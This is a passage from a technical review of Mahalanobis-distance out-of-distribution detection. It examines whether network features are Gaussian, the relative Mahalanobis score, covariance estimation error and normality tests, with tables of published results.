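But this does not force the features to be Gaussian. Maximum likelihood normally fits a distribution to fixed data, whereas here training can also change the features. For any fixed covariance, the likelihood term is lowest when every feature vector lies exactly on its class mean. Its average over a class depends only on the mean and variances of the features, so it is the same for a Gaussian class as for a skewed or heavy-tailed one with the same mean and variances. The loss therefore favours compact classes much more directly than Gaussian ones. The main evidence that it produces Gaussian features remains the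 two-dimensional MNIST plot.

The loss did improve classification. The table gives error rates in percent.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | With center loss | Gaussian mixture loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small network with 100 features | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10, 110-layer ResNet | 6.43 | 5.32 | 4.96 |
| CIFAR-100, 13-layer network | 21.60 | 21.05 | 20.76 |
| ImageNet, 101-layer ResNet | 23.5 | – | 22.7 |

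The cross-entropy result for CIFAR-10 comes from the original ResNet paper, so differences in training may account for part of that gap.

The only test on abnormal inputs used adversarially perturbed MNIST images and no OOD datasets. The equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector misses perturbed images as often as it flags clean ones, was 37.7% for cross-entropy, 10.2% with center loss and 3.1% with the Gaussian mixture loss. However, the networks differed in their detection scores as well as their training. The cross-entropy network used its largest logit, and the other two used Euclidean distance to the mean of the predicted class. A distance score might have improved the cross-entropy result too.

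The 2020 successor by Wan and colleagues gives every class the identity matrix as its covariance and replaces the likelihood term with the average squared distance to all the class means:

$$\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^C\|z-\mu_k\|^2 = \|z-\bar\mu\|^2+\frac1C\sum_{k=1}^C\|\mu_k-\bar\mu\|^2,$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the class means. They derive it as a bound on the likelihood of the whole mixture, because maximising that likelihood directly lets the features collapse to the origin or grow without limit. The right-hand side shows that the new term draws every feature vector towards the centre of all the classes, and the class means towards one another. Only the classification term favours a feature's own class mean, so the Gaussian shape has even less direct support than in the 2018 version.

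Wan and colleagues also show that the loss is approximately lowest when the class means are all equally far apart, as they are under neural collapse. Their derivation assumes the features are already Gaussian with identity covariance. On ImageNet, the new loss reduced the error of a ResNet-50 from 24.7% to 23.3% and of a ResNet-101 from 23.6% to 22.5%.

Their detection experiment is more informative than the earlier one because it applies the same score, a kernel density estimate, to both kinds of network. This score needs no Gaussian assumption, since it measures how densely the training features surround a test feature. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for four types of adversarial attack was between 60% and 85% after cross-entropy training and about 99% after training with the Gaussian mixture loss. The attacker knew the network but not the detector. The result is good evidence that the loss makes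 adversarial examples easier to detect, but the experiment doesn't test ordinary OOD images. An attack changes an image to move its features across a class boundary, whereas the features of an OOD image can lie anywhere.

*MAD-OOD* (Ige, Kiekintveld and colleagues, 2025) applies a stricter class model to malware, classified from images of the program files. It treats each malware family as a spherical Gaussian, with the same variance in every direction. A sample counts as familiar if its distance to at least one family centre is within one standard deviation of that family's average distance. A second network then combines this result with the first classifier's prediction and the image. In the paper's comparison, the detector had an AUROC of 90.6%, against 84.6% for the next best method. On another dataset, MaleVis, it reached 91.1%.

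These results provide little evidence about the Gaussian model. Ige and colleagues train the first network with ordinary cross-entropy and no loss term to make its classes spherical, and they do not test the class model without the second network. They state that the method needs no OOD data for training, but they describe training and validation sets that include OOD samples. The detection rule is also strict, because if the standardised distances to a family were normally distributed, 32% of its own members would fall outside the accepted range.

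### Whether tighter classes help

Haas, Yolland and Rabus (2022) connected collapse with better detection in *Linking Neural Collapse and L2 Normalization with Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Ray (2026) says in *Don't Collapse Your Features* that they showed L2 normalisation brings on neural collapse early in training and improves OOD detection. Yang and colleagues give a nearly opposite account of the same work, in which features close to collapse harm detection and normalisation partly offsets the harm. The title of the 2022 paper fits Ray's account better.

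Even on that account, collapse may not be the cause of the improvement. Normalising features during training changes them in at least two ways, either of which could help. The network can no longer reduce its loss by lengthening the features, so the classes tighten sooner, and differences in length disappear. Müller and Hein later normalised the features of already trained networks, which removes differences in length without further training.

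Ray's own experiment suggests that tightening the classes can be harmful. It uses a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and computes Mahalanobis distances from the normalised features of two layers. A small network, the calibration head, combines the distance with the largest cosine similarity to a class mean and the entropy of the softmax probabilities. Adding center loss to the training raised the ratio of between-class to within-class distances from 2.5 to 7.5. The table compares accuracy and AUROC, in percent, with and without center loss.

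| Measure | With center loss | Without center loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 accuracy | 93.40 | 93.11 |
| AUROC, SVHN | 91.63 | 93.72 |
| AUROC, 50 classes of CIFAR-100 | 89.55 | 90.79 |
| AUROC, Gaussian noise | 99.80 | 100.00 |
| Mean AUROC | 93.66 | 94.83 |

Center loss lowered the mean AUROC from 94.83% to 93.66%, although accuracy rose slightly. The calibration head was trained on 5,000 SVHN images and on Gaussian noise, so two of the three OOD test sets contain the same kind of input as its training data, though the SVHN test images were different. In the version with center loss, leaving SVHN out of the head's training raised the AUROC on SVHN from 91.63% to 92.22%, so the overlap does not seem to have inflated that result. Ray's text reports a fall to 89.14%, but that figure is for CIFAR-100.

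Random variation is a more serious concern. Ray trained the version with center loss five times, and its mean AUROC ranged from 92.1% to 94.5%, with a standard deviation of 0.85 points. Ray trained the version without center loss only once, and its 94.83% is only slightly above the best of those five results. The evidence from CIFAR-100, which was not a source of OOD examples in the head's training, is stronger. The five runs with center loss averaged 89.30% there, with a standard deviation of only 0.39 points, while the single run without it reached 90.79%. Several runs without center loss would settle whether the difference is real.

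Ray suggests two explanations. The tighter clusters may compress the space between classes where OOD inputs could stand out, or they may make the covariance matrix nearly singular. The first is hard to reconcile with the measured ratio, which shows that the classes moved further apart relative to their size. The second would require the variances to shrink unequally or to fall so low that the ridge matters, but Ray does not report the variances. The experiment also evaluates the calibration head's output instead of the Mahalanobis score alone, so center loss may have worsened the results through the cosine similarity or the softmax entropy.

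Yang and colleagues propose a more specific way that collapse could harm detection. If all the training images come from one domain, features that distinguish it from other domains do not help to separate the classes, so training may suppress these features, even for images from other domains. A network trained on tissue slides could then map a photograph of a car to features close to those of tissue. Without a ridge, the Mahalanobis distance could still enlarge a small remaining difference, but a ridge limits this enlargement and may leave the difference too small to matter.

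Their measurements support part of this account. In six of the eight datasets, the features' variance was spread over roughly as many directions as there were classes. But the suppression was incomplete, since outside the main class directions, OOD features were still larger on average than ID features in 28 of 30 data splits from these six datasets and in all ten splits from the other two.

To restore the suppressed directions, Yang and colleagues added a training task that uses DINOv2, a vision model trained without labels on images from many domains. The classifier learns to predict the part of DINOv2's features that remains after removing the directions that separate the classes. This lowered the Mahalanobis detector's FPR95 on images from other domains by an average of 11.6 percentage points with ResNet-50. The variance spread over more directions in 39 of 40 splits. The method provides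 both this wider spread and what DINOv2 had learned about other domains, so either could explain the gain.

Features with little class structure have the opposite weakness. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, DINOv2's own features gave an FPR95 of 1.1% on images from other domains, but 81.2% on held-out classes from the same domain.

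## 2021 to 2022: near-OOD failures, relative distance and estimation error

Held-out classes from the training domain, which DINOv2's features detected poorly, are a form of near-OOD data. Ren and colleagues studied this weakness in 2021. They argued that near-OOD inputs resemble the training data along most feature directions, and that random variation along those directions hides the few differences. To correct for this, they subtracted the marginal distance from the class distance. In *Out-of-distribution Detection in High-dimensional Data Using Mahalanobis Distance*, Maciejewski, Walkowiak and Szyc (2022) examined another source of noise, the error in estimating a large covariance matrix.

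### How shared directions hide a difference

Ren and colleagues split the squared distance by eigenvector for a Wide ResNet with 640 features, trained on CIFAR-100. Along the 120 directions with the most variance, CIFAR-10 images were clearly farther from the class means on average than CIFAR-100 images, but along the other 520 the two datasets were about equally far. Those 520 directions don't help detect CIFAR-10 images, but they contribute a large part of the total distance, and their contribution varies from image to image.

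Ren and colleagues isolated the effect in a simulation with two Gaussian classes and 1,024 independent features, each with a standard deviation of 0.25. The class means were $-1$ and $1$ in the first feature and 0 in all the others. The OOD inputs differed only in their first-feature means, which were $-3$ and $3$. Each OOD mean was eight standard deviations from the nearest class mean, so the first feature alone separates the groups almost perfectly. The Mahalanobis score nevertheless had an AUROC of only 83.13%.

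The chi-squared distribution explains this figure. The shift raises the average squared distance of OOD inputs by 64, but the squared distance, summed over all 1,024 features, has a standard deviation of 45 for ID inputs and 48 for OOD inputs. A normal approximation with these numbers gives an AUROC of 83.4%. The classes in this simulation are exactly Gaussian and share a covariance, so the detector can fail on near-OOD inputs even when its assumptions hold.

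The best detector ranks inputs by the ratio of their ID density to their OOD density. Ranking by ID density alone is best only if OOD inputs are spread evenly over feature space. Near-OOD inputs instead cluster where the training data lie, so ID density alone is a poor way to detect them.

### The relative Mahalanobis score

The OOD density is unknown, so Ren and colleagues used the marginal score's single Gaussian as a stand-in. With mean $\hat\mu_0$ and covariance $\hat\Sigma_0$, the marginal distance and the relative Mahalanobis score are

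$$D_0^2(z) = (z-\hat\mu_0)^\top\hat\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\hat\mu_0), \qquad R(x) = -\min_c\left[D_c^2(z)-D_0^2(z)\right].$$

As with the ordinary score, a high value marks a familiar input. Taking the logarithm of the ratio of the two Gaussian densities gives

$$2\ln\frac{\mathcal N(z;\hat\mu_c,\hat\Sigma)}{\mathcal N(z;\hat\mu_0,\hat\Sigma_0)} = D_0^2(z)-D_c^2(z)+\ln\frac{|\hat\Sigma_0|}{|\hat\Sigma|}.$$

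The last term is the same for every input and class, so $R(x)$ ranks inputs in the same order as the likelihood ratio between the best-fitting class and the background.

After whitening, the class and marginal distances differ only in the dimensions that separate the class means, so subtracting one from the other cancels the remaining dimensions exactly. For the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100, the relative score therefore depends on at most 99 of the 640 dimensions. A network with fewer features than classes may have no dimension that cancels completely, but the subtraction still reduces the weight of dimensions in which the class means hardly differ.

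A small example has two equally common classes, and every feature has a variance of 1 within each class. The feature $u$ has mean 3 in one class and $-3$ in the other, so its marginal variance is $1+9=10$. Another 100 features have mean 0 in both classes. The sum of their squares, $S$, averages 100 with a standard deviation of 14.

| Input | $u$ | $S$ | Class distance | Marginal distance | Relative score |
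|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, ID | 4 | 115 | 1 + 115 = 116 | 1.6 + 115 = 116.6 | 0.6 |
| B, OOD | 0 | 95 | 9 + 95 = 104 | 0 + 95 = 95 | −9 |
| C, OOD | 4 | 400 | 1 + 400 = 401 | 1.6 + 400 = 401.6 | 0.6 |

The ordinary score ranks B as more familiar than A because A has a larger $S$. The relative score cancels $S$ and ranks them correctly. But it also gives C the same score as A, although $S=400$ is practically impossible for either class, so it discards the kind of evidence that made SVHN easy to detect in the 2020 experiments. Real far-OOD images, however, usually differ in the class directions too. *A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective on Mahalanobis Distance for Out of Distribution Detection* reports that the relative score's average far-OOD AUROC was at least as high as the ordinary score's on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet.

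### Results before and after the correction

Ren and colleagues tested the score on images, text and DNA. The text came from CLINC, a collection of requests to a dialogue system, and the OOD requests fit none of the known intents. The genomics benchmark contains DNA sequences of 250 base pairs, with ten classes of bacteria for training and 60 others as OOD data. The table gives AUROCs in percent. BERT is a pretrained language model, and for genomics Ren and colleagues pretrained a similar model on DNA.

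| Network | ID and OOD data | Mahalanobis | Relative | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 74.91 | 81.01 | 80.14 |
| Wide ResNet, trained from scratch | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 | 88.49 | 89.71 | 89.27 |
| Convolutional network, trained from scratch | Genomics | 53.10 | 68.98 | 66.53 |
| ViT-B, pretrained only | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 67.19 | 79.91 | – |
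| ViT-B, fine-tuned | CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 | 94.42 | 93.09 | 92.30 |
| BERT, pretrained only | CLINC | 75.48 | 91.98 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | CLINC | 97.92 | 97.62 | 96.99 |
| BERT, pretrained only | Genomics | 48.46 | 60.36 | – |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Genomics | 55.87 | 72.04 | 72.02 |

The correction helped most where the ordinary score was weak. On pretrained features without fine-tuning, it raised the AUROC in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 17 points. After fine-tuning, the ordinary score was slightly better for ViT-B and on CLINC. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning leaves few features that all classes share, so the correction has little to cancel. On genomics, however, the correction still raised the AUROC by 16 points after fine-tuning.

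The gains over the largest softmax probability were much smaller, at 0.9 points for the Wide ResNet on CIFAR-100 and practically zero for the fine-tuned genomics model. In these cases the correction mainly brought the Mahalanobis detector up to the level of this simple baseline.

The relative score was also less sensitive to the length of training. As the convolutional genomics network trained from 50,000 to 500,000 steps, its test accuracy rose from 82.2% to 85.7%, but the ordinary score's AUROC fell from 66.2% to 53.1%. The relative score improved with accuracy and then levelled off. During BERT's fine-tuning on genomics, the ordinary score's AUROC briefly reached 77.5%, above the relative score's final result, but identifying that point in training would require OOD data.

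### Compensation, not repair

The relative score keeps the original class model and adds the marginal Gaussian, which fits the features even worse. It does not make the features more Gaussian. In the simulation, the correction raised the AUROC from 83% to 100% even though the class model was already correct.

The correction can make some violations irrelevant, because directions that cancel have no effect on the score, however the features are distributed along them. In the earlier counterexample with features $u$ and $v$, the mean of $v$ is the same in both classes, so the relative score does not depend on $v$. The detector no longer rejects the 2% of ID inputs at $v=\pm7$, but it can also no longer detect the OOD inputs at $v=\pm2$, for which the AUROC falls from 95% to 50%.

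On CIFAR-100 against CIFAR-10, Ren and colleagues also replaced the Gaussians with normalising flows, which can represent non-Gaussian shapes. The class density alone then had an AUROC of 76.10%, only 1.2 points above the Gaussian version. Dividing by the density from a background flow raised it to 78.34%, still below the 81.01% of the same ratio computed with Gaussians. Non-Gaussian shape therefore does not seem to be the main cause of this near-OOD failure. The evidence is limited because the flows had only one layer and CIFAR-100 has only 500 training images per class.

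*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective* gives another justification for the relative score. It uses a mixture model in which a new input may belong to a known class or a new one. If the classes are large, share a covariance and lie far apart, the relative score closely tracks the log-odds that the input belongs to a known class. On CIFAR-10, the two scores had the same AUROCs to two decimal places. This interpretation still assumes that the classes are Gaussian.

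### Estimation error with truly Gaussian features

The calculations so far assume that the covariance matrix is known or can be estimated accurately from the available data. Maciejewski and colleagues drew training and test examples from the same Gaussian, fitted a mean and covariance to the training examples, and measured how far both groups lay from the fitted model. The test examples lay farther out than the training examples, and the gap grew with the number of dimensions. An estimator designed to resist outliers made the gap larger.

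The size of this gap follows from a standard result about Gaussian samples. Suppose the estimated covariance has $\nu$ degrees of freedom, which is $N-1$ for $N$ examples of one class and $N-C$ for a covariance shared by $C$ classes. If $\nu > d+1$, then

$$\mathbb E\left[\hat\Sigma^{-1}\right] = \frac{\nu}{\nu-d-1}\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad \mathbb E\left[D^2(z)\right] = \frac{d\,\nu}{\nu-d-1}$$

for a fresh input $z$ from the class. The formula ignores the much smaller error in the class mean. For 512 features, it gives the following values.

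| Degrees of freedom | Expected squared distance of a fresh input |
|---|---|
| True covariance | 512 |
| 49,900 (all of CIFAR-100, shared) | 517 |
| 5,000 | 571 |
| 1,000 | 1,051 |
| 499 (one CIFAR-100 class) | undefined, because the matrix is singular |

With 1,000 degrees of freedom, a held-out sample from the class appears about twice as far away as the chi-squared distribution predicts, even though the features are exactly Gaussian. A test that compares held-out distances with that distribution can therefore reject the Gaussian model when the only problem is too little data.

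*Why your model parameter confidences might be too optimistic* (Hartlap, Simon and Schneider, 2006) showed that the same bias makes astronomers' confidence regions too small. The usual correction, which *Parameter inference with estimated covariance matrices* (2015) also gives, multiplies the inverse matrix by $(\nu-d-1)/\nu$. With a shared covariance, this rescales every distance by the same factor, so it cannot change AUROC or FPR95. With separate covariances, the factor depends on class size, so the correction can change both metrics. Without the correction, and with 512 features, a new member of an ImageNet class with 732 images has an expected squared distance of 1,717 from its own class, compared with 846 for a class with 1,300 images.

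Errors that vary between directions do more harm than the average bias. If the true variance is 1 in all 512 directions and $\nu$ is 1,000, the estimated variances along the estimated eigenvectors range from about 0.08 to 2.9, so the detector gives some directions 12 times their proper weight and others about a third of it. For large $d$ and $\nu$, this uneven weighting multiplies the gap between the scores of ID inputs and slightly displaced OOD inputs, measured in standard deviations, by $\sqrt{1-d/\nu}$. With 512 features, the factor is 0.995 for the covariance shared across CIFAR-100, 0.95 for $\nu=5{,}000$ and 0.70 for $\nu=1{,}000$.

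In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) showed how covariance estimation error affects detection with real features. They fine-tuned RoBERTa on the ROSTD intent dataset with only five examples per class. When they estimated the 768-dimensional covariance from the same 60 examples, the AUROC was 85.0%. When they kept the network but estimated the covariance from about 30,000 examples, the AUROC rose to 98.9%, close to the 99.8% of a network trained on all the data. Most of the loss therefore came from the poor covariance estimate rather than the few-shot features.

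Such data are rarely available, so Talur and colleagues also tried shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha = (1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma + \alpha\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}\hat\Sigma}{d}\,I .$$

This raises the smallest estimated variances and makes the matrix invertible. With $\alpha=0.1$ and five examples per class, it increased the AUROC on ROSTD from 85.1% to 94.4%. On CLINC with ten examples per class (1,500 in total), it made no difference.

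### The minimum detectable distance

Maciejewski and colleagues quantified how estimation error limits detection. With 2,000 features and 5,000 training examples in a class, they found that the detector could recognise an OOD input only if its unsquared Mahalanobis distance from the fitted class exceeded 62. With 20,000 examples, this minimum fell to 50.

These limits mark the outer edge of the ID test inputs. By the formula above, ID test inputs typically lie at a distance of 58 with 5,000 examples and 47 with 20,000. Even with the true covariance, they would lie at about 45, the square root of 2,000, so more data can lower the limit only slightly below 50. The limit is not a sharp boundary, because closer OOD inputs still receive lower scores on average.

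In a related simulation, Maciejewski and colleagues gave every feature a variance of 1 and moved the OOD mean 8 units from the class mean. With 5,000 training examples, the ID and OOD distances overlapped heavily. With 50,000, the t statistic they used to measure separation rose from 39 to 154, but mostly because they also used ten times as many test examples. The factor $\sqrt{1-d/\nu}$ implies that AUROC improved much less, from about 71% to 75%, and even the true covariance would give only 76%. Most of the difficulty comes from the 2,000 dimensions, as in Ren and colleagues' simulation. At a shift of 32 units, the OOD inputs were easy to distinguish despite the estimation error.

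Estimation error is decisive when there are hardly more training examples than features. With two classes of 1,000 training examples each and 2,000 features, the shared-covariance detector had an AUROC of about 50%. The local outlier factor, which compares how densely training examples surround an input and its neighbours, stayed above 80%. The comparison somewhat favours the local outlier factor because it uses Euclidean distance, which is the right distance when all features are independent and have equal variance.

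### Why a false shared covariance can win

A shared covariance is wrong if the classes have different covariances, but its estimate uses far more data. For 512 features, one covariance matrix has 131,328 distinct entries, and separate matrices for 100 classes have about 13 million. CIFAR-100 has 500 images per class, fewer than the number of features, so the separate matrices cannot be inverted.

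To illustrate the trade-off, suppose a class has a variance of 1.25 in half of its 512 directions and 0.75 in the other half, while the shared covariance has a variance of 1 in all of them. The OOD features have the same variances as the class, but their mean is slightly offset from the class mean, by the same amount in every direction. The shared covariance, if known accurately, preserves 91% of the separation that the class's true covariance would give, even though it is wrong for this class. An estimate of the class's own covariance preserves only 70% with 1,000 degrees of freedom, which is worse than the shared covariance, but 95% with 5,000, which is better.

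Statisticians found the same pattern in classification. *Partially Pooled Covariance Matrix Estimation in Discriminant Analysis* reports that LDA often outperforms QDA on small training sets, even when the class covariances differ substantially. Friedman (1988), in *Regularized Discriminant Analysis*, proposed a compromise between the two methods, using one parameter to move each class covariance towards the shared one and another to shrink the result towards a multiple of the identity.

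*A Bayesian Nonparametric Perspective* made a similar comparison for OOD detection. Its separate class covariances use a prior that pulls each one towards the average, which keeps them invertible even for small classes. The table gives AUROCs in percent.

| ID dataset | Training images per class | Features | Near-OOD, shared | Near-OOD, separate | Far-OOD, shared | Far-OOD, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
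| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 512 | 89.83 | 90.63 | 92.42 | 93.50 |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 512 | 80.17 | 79.22 | 82.98 | 81.20 |
| ImageNet | about 1,280 | 768 | 79.28 | 70.66 | 92.70 | 86.31 |

Separate covariances outperformed a shared covariance only on CIFAR-10, which has about ten times as many images per class as features. On ImageNet they scored 6 to 9 points lower, even though the same paper had found that the class covariances differ. A simpler model that gives each class its own variances but ignores correlations between features did better than the shared covariance on near-OOD data (80.60%) but worse on far-OOD data (90.85%). Modeling class differences can therefore help if the model has few enough parameters to estimate them.

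Sharing a covariance matrix across classes did not always work better in Maciejewski and colleagues' experiments. They compared four distances on the features of a ResNet-101 trained on CIFAR-10 and a DenseNet-169 trained on CIFAR-100. The AUROCs, in percent, were:

| ID dataset | OOD dataset | Euclidean | Separate variances only | Shared covariance | Separate covariances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
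| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 93.0 | 86.6 | 91.1 | 89.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 87.4 | 86.3 | 78.2 | 85.9 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 75.2 | 85.9 | 81.8 | 81.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 73.3 | 69.8 | 65.7 | 69.4 |

The shared covariance was slightly better than separate ones against SVHN but the worst of the four on both near-OOD pairs, where Euclidean distance did best. This fits Ren and colleagues' explanation, because Euclidean distance gives little weight to the many low-variance directions. The results for separate covariances on CIFAR-100 are harder to interpret because, with 1,664 features and 500 images per class, the covariance matrices are singular and the results depend on what replaced the inverse.

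Reducing the dimension also makes separate covariances easier to estimate. Shin and Kim (2026), in *Don't Replace, Complement*, give each ImageNet class its own covariance in only 16 dimensions. They choose the directions most active for that class using a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. With up to 300 images per class, the expected distance of a new input is only about 6% too large. They add this distance to a Mahalanobis score on L2-normalised features. The near-OOD AUROCs, in percent, were as follows.

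| Added distance | ViT-B | ResNet-50 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.87 | 74.71 | 78.92 |
| 16 dimensions, shared covariance | 80.61 | 74.79 | 80.35 |
| 16 dimensions, separate covariances | 81.23 | 78.22 | 80.90 |
| All dimensions, separate covariances with shrinkage | 80.52 | 75.58 | 79.11 |

In 16 dimensions, separate covariances did better than the shared one on all three networks, by 3.4 points on ResNet-50 and about 0.6 on the others. They also did better in 16 dimensions than in the full space. The choice of directions mattered as much as their number, since separate covariances in 16 random dimensions brought no improvement.

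## 2021 to 2025: what statistical tests of normality found

Detection results are indirect evidence about whether features are Gaussian, because a Mahalanobis detector can fail on Gaussian features and succeed on non-Gaussian ones. Four studies between 2021 and 2025 tested for normality directly. One rejected it for every feature, while another rejected it for fewer than a tenth of the distributions it tested. Much of the disagreement comes from differences in how the studies ran their tests.

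### Three tests

A normality test calculates a p-value, the probability that a sample from a Gaussian would deviate from normality at least as much as the observed sample. The test rejects normality if the p-value is below a chosen level, often 5%.

- The Shapiro-Wilk test sorts the values and compares them with the sorted values expected from a normal sample. Its statistic $W$ is close to the squared correlation between the two, so 1 means a perfect fit.
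- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test compares the share of the sample below each point with the share a Gaussian predicts, and uses the largest gap.
- The Henze-Zirkler test examines whole vectors. It whitens the sample and compares its characteristic function (the Fourier transform of its distribution) with that of a standard multivariate Gaussian.

The Shapiro-Wilk and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests check one coordinate of the feature vector at a time. If the whole vector is Gaussian, every coordinate is Gaussian too, so a single non-Gaussian coordinate rules out joint normality. But the vector may not be jointly Gaussian even if every coordinate is.

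### Four conflicting results

In *Evaluating generative networks using Gaussian mixtures of image features* (2021), Luzi, Ortiz Marrero and colleagues examined a popular quality score for image generators that fits a single Gaussian to the 2,048 penultimate-layer features of the classifier Inception-v3. They tested these features and those of three other ImageNet classifiers for normality, and every coordinate failed at the 1% level.

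Gomes, Alberge and colleagues (2022), in *IGEOOD*, tested each layer of a DenseNet separately for each class. The average $W$ was close to 1 in the earlier layers but lower in the last block, which produces the penultimate features. They concluded that the Gaussian assumption sometimes fails in that block, but advised caution because they had tested only single coordinates.

In *GHOST*, Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) proposed a detector that gives each class its own mean and variances but ignores correlations. It adds up how many standard deviations each feature lies from the predicted class's mean, then divides the largest logit by this sum. They tested every combination of class and feature in four ImageNet networks for normality and found that it "still generally holds".

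In *Out-of-Distribution Detection from Small Training Sets using Bayesian Neural Network Classifiers*, Raina and Schmah (2025) tested the normality of logits instead of penultimate features. Their MNIST classifier has random weights, so each draw of the weights gives different logits for the same image. For each digit, they collected the correct class's logit from 500 draws for each of 1,000 images, and tested a random subsample.

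| Study | What each test covered | Values per test | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luzi and colleagues | One feature, all classes together | 50,000 | Kolmogorov-Smirnov | 100% rejected |
| Gomes and colleagues | One feature in one class | Not stated | Shapiro-Wilk | $W$ near 1, but lower in the last block |
| Rabinowitz and colleagues | One feature in one class | Not stated | Shapiro-Wilk, corrected for many tests | 0.56% to 8.27% rejected |
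| Raina and Schmah | The correct class's logit for one digit | 5,000 | Shapiro-Wilk | All ten digits rejected, with $W$ from 0.983 to 0.998 |

### Pooled classes

A Mahalanobis detector assumes that the features within each class are Gaussian, but Luzi and colleagues tested all 1,000 classes together. A mixture of Gaussian classes is generally not Gaussian. With 50,000 images, a gap of about 0.7 percentage points between the empirical and Gaussian cumulative distributions is enough for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test to reject normality at the 1% level.

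A single class can cause a gap of this size. Suppose a feature is exactly Gaussian with a variance of 1 in every class, and its mean is 0 in 999 classes and 10 in the remaining one. The pooled distribution differs from a Gaussian with the same mean and variance by 1.3 percentage points, so the test would reject normality even though every class is Gaussian.

Pooling the classes does not fully explain the departure from normality, however. These features are averages of ReLU outputs, so they cannot be negative, and the histograms that Luzi and colleagues plot have a spike near zero. If a feature's mean is one standard deviation above zero, a Gaussian with the same mean and variance would put 16% of its probability below zero, where the feature has none. That gap is more than 20 times what the test needs to reject normality. Features are also nonnegative within each class, but measuring how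 much this matters there requires testing the classes separately.

### Sample size

A p-value depends on the size of the departure from normality and the amount of data. The logits for the digit 0 failed the test even though their $W$ of 0.9984 is very close to a perfect fit. The table gives the lowest $W$ that passes, calculated with the approximation that standard software uses. The stricter level is roughly the one that applied in GHOST's tests.

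| Values per test | Lowest $W$ that passes at 5% | Lowest $W$ that passes at 0.000004% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.954 | 0.74 |
| 1,300 | 0.998 | 0.989 |
| 5,000 | 0.9993 | 0.997 |

The lowest $W$ among the ten digits, 0.983, would have passed easily at the 5% level with 50 values. Gomes and colleagues' $W$ values near 1 are therefore compatible with Raina and Schmah's rejections. A $W$ near 1 indicates that a coordinate departs only slightly from normality, which a large enough sample can still detect.

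Ahnouch and Elaachak (2026), in *Whitening Inverts the Hierarchy*, showed how sample size affects test results on a single set of features. They ran 5,000 images through CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and whitened the features. They then applied the Anderson-Darling test, which is related to Kolmogorov-Smirnov but gives more weight to the tails. When they split the images into groups of 250, 98.7% of the coordinate tests passed. With all 5,000 images in one group, only 26.4% passed, compared with 96.4% for simulated Gaussian data.

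The MNIST p-values probably overstate the evidence against normality, because the test assumes independent values. The 5,000 values for each digit include about five draws per image, and draws for the same image tend to be similar. The results are also weak evidence about penultimate features, because random weights in the last layer can make the logits non-Gaussian even if the features are Gaussian.

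### GHOST's rejection rates

Rabinowitz and colleagues applied the Shapiro-Wilk test to 1,280 features in each of 1,000 classes for MAE-H, a large vision transformer. They rejected normality for 2.79% of these 1,280,000 distributions and for 3.13% of the distributions from ConvNeXtV2-H, a convolutional network. They described these rates as expected with 95% confidence.

Rabinowitz and colleagues used Holm's correction for multiple tests. Without correction, tests at the 5% level falsely reject about 5% of normal distributions. For $m$ tests, Holm's correction compares the smallest p-value with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. This keeps the probability of any false rejection at or below 5%.

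If all the MAE-H distributions were normal, there would be at least a 95% chance of no rejections, but the reported rate amounts to about 35,700 rejections. Even if the correction was applied to each class separately, only about 50 false rejections would be expected across all classes. Almost all the rejected distributions are therefore non-normal, and the reported rates are evidence against the Gaussian assumption.

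Passing the test is weak evidence that a distribution is normal, because the correction also makes departures from normality much harder to detect. With over a million tests, a p-value must be below about 0.00000004 to reject normality. If each test used 50 images, the number per class in ImageNet's validation set, an exponentially distributed feature would usually pass. Its $W$ is about 0.82 in large samples, and the test would reject normality only below 0.74. With 1,300 images it would fail, but a feature with a $W$ of 0.99 would still pass. The true share of non-normal distributions could therefore be much higher than the reported rates.

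Rabinowitz and colleagues also linked DenseNet-121's higher rejection rate to its weaker detection results. The table compares the rejection rates with AUROCs on NINCO, in percent.

| Network | Distributions rejected | GHOST | Largest softmax probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-T | 0.56 | 85 | 82 |
| MAE-H | 2.79 | 91 | 83 |
| ConvNeXtV2-H | 3.13 | 89 | 83 |
| DenseNet-121 | 8.27 | 82 | 79 |

Swin-T had the fewest rejections, but GHOST improved on the softmax score by only 3 points with that model, the same as with DenseNet-121 and less than with the other two models. DenseNet-121 was also the least accurate classifier by 7 points, which could explain its results just as well.

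### Normal coordinates without a normal joint distribution

The detector assumes that a class's features are jointly Gaussian, which testing each coordinate separately cannot establish. Let $X$ be a standard normal variable, and let $Y$ equal $X$ or $-X$ with equal probability. Then $Y$ is also standard normal, so no test of single coordinates can detect a problem, yet every point $(X, Y)$ lies on one of two diagonal lines. Because $X$ and $Y$ are uncorrelated, the covariance matrix is the identity, and the point $(2,0)$ has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 4. A detector with the usual threshold of 5.99 accepts this point, although the class has no features there. Ahnouch and Elaachak describe similar distributions in any number of dimensions.

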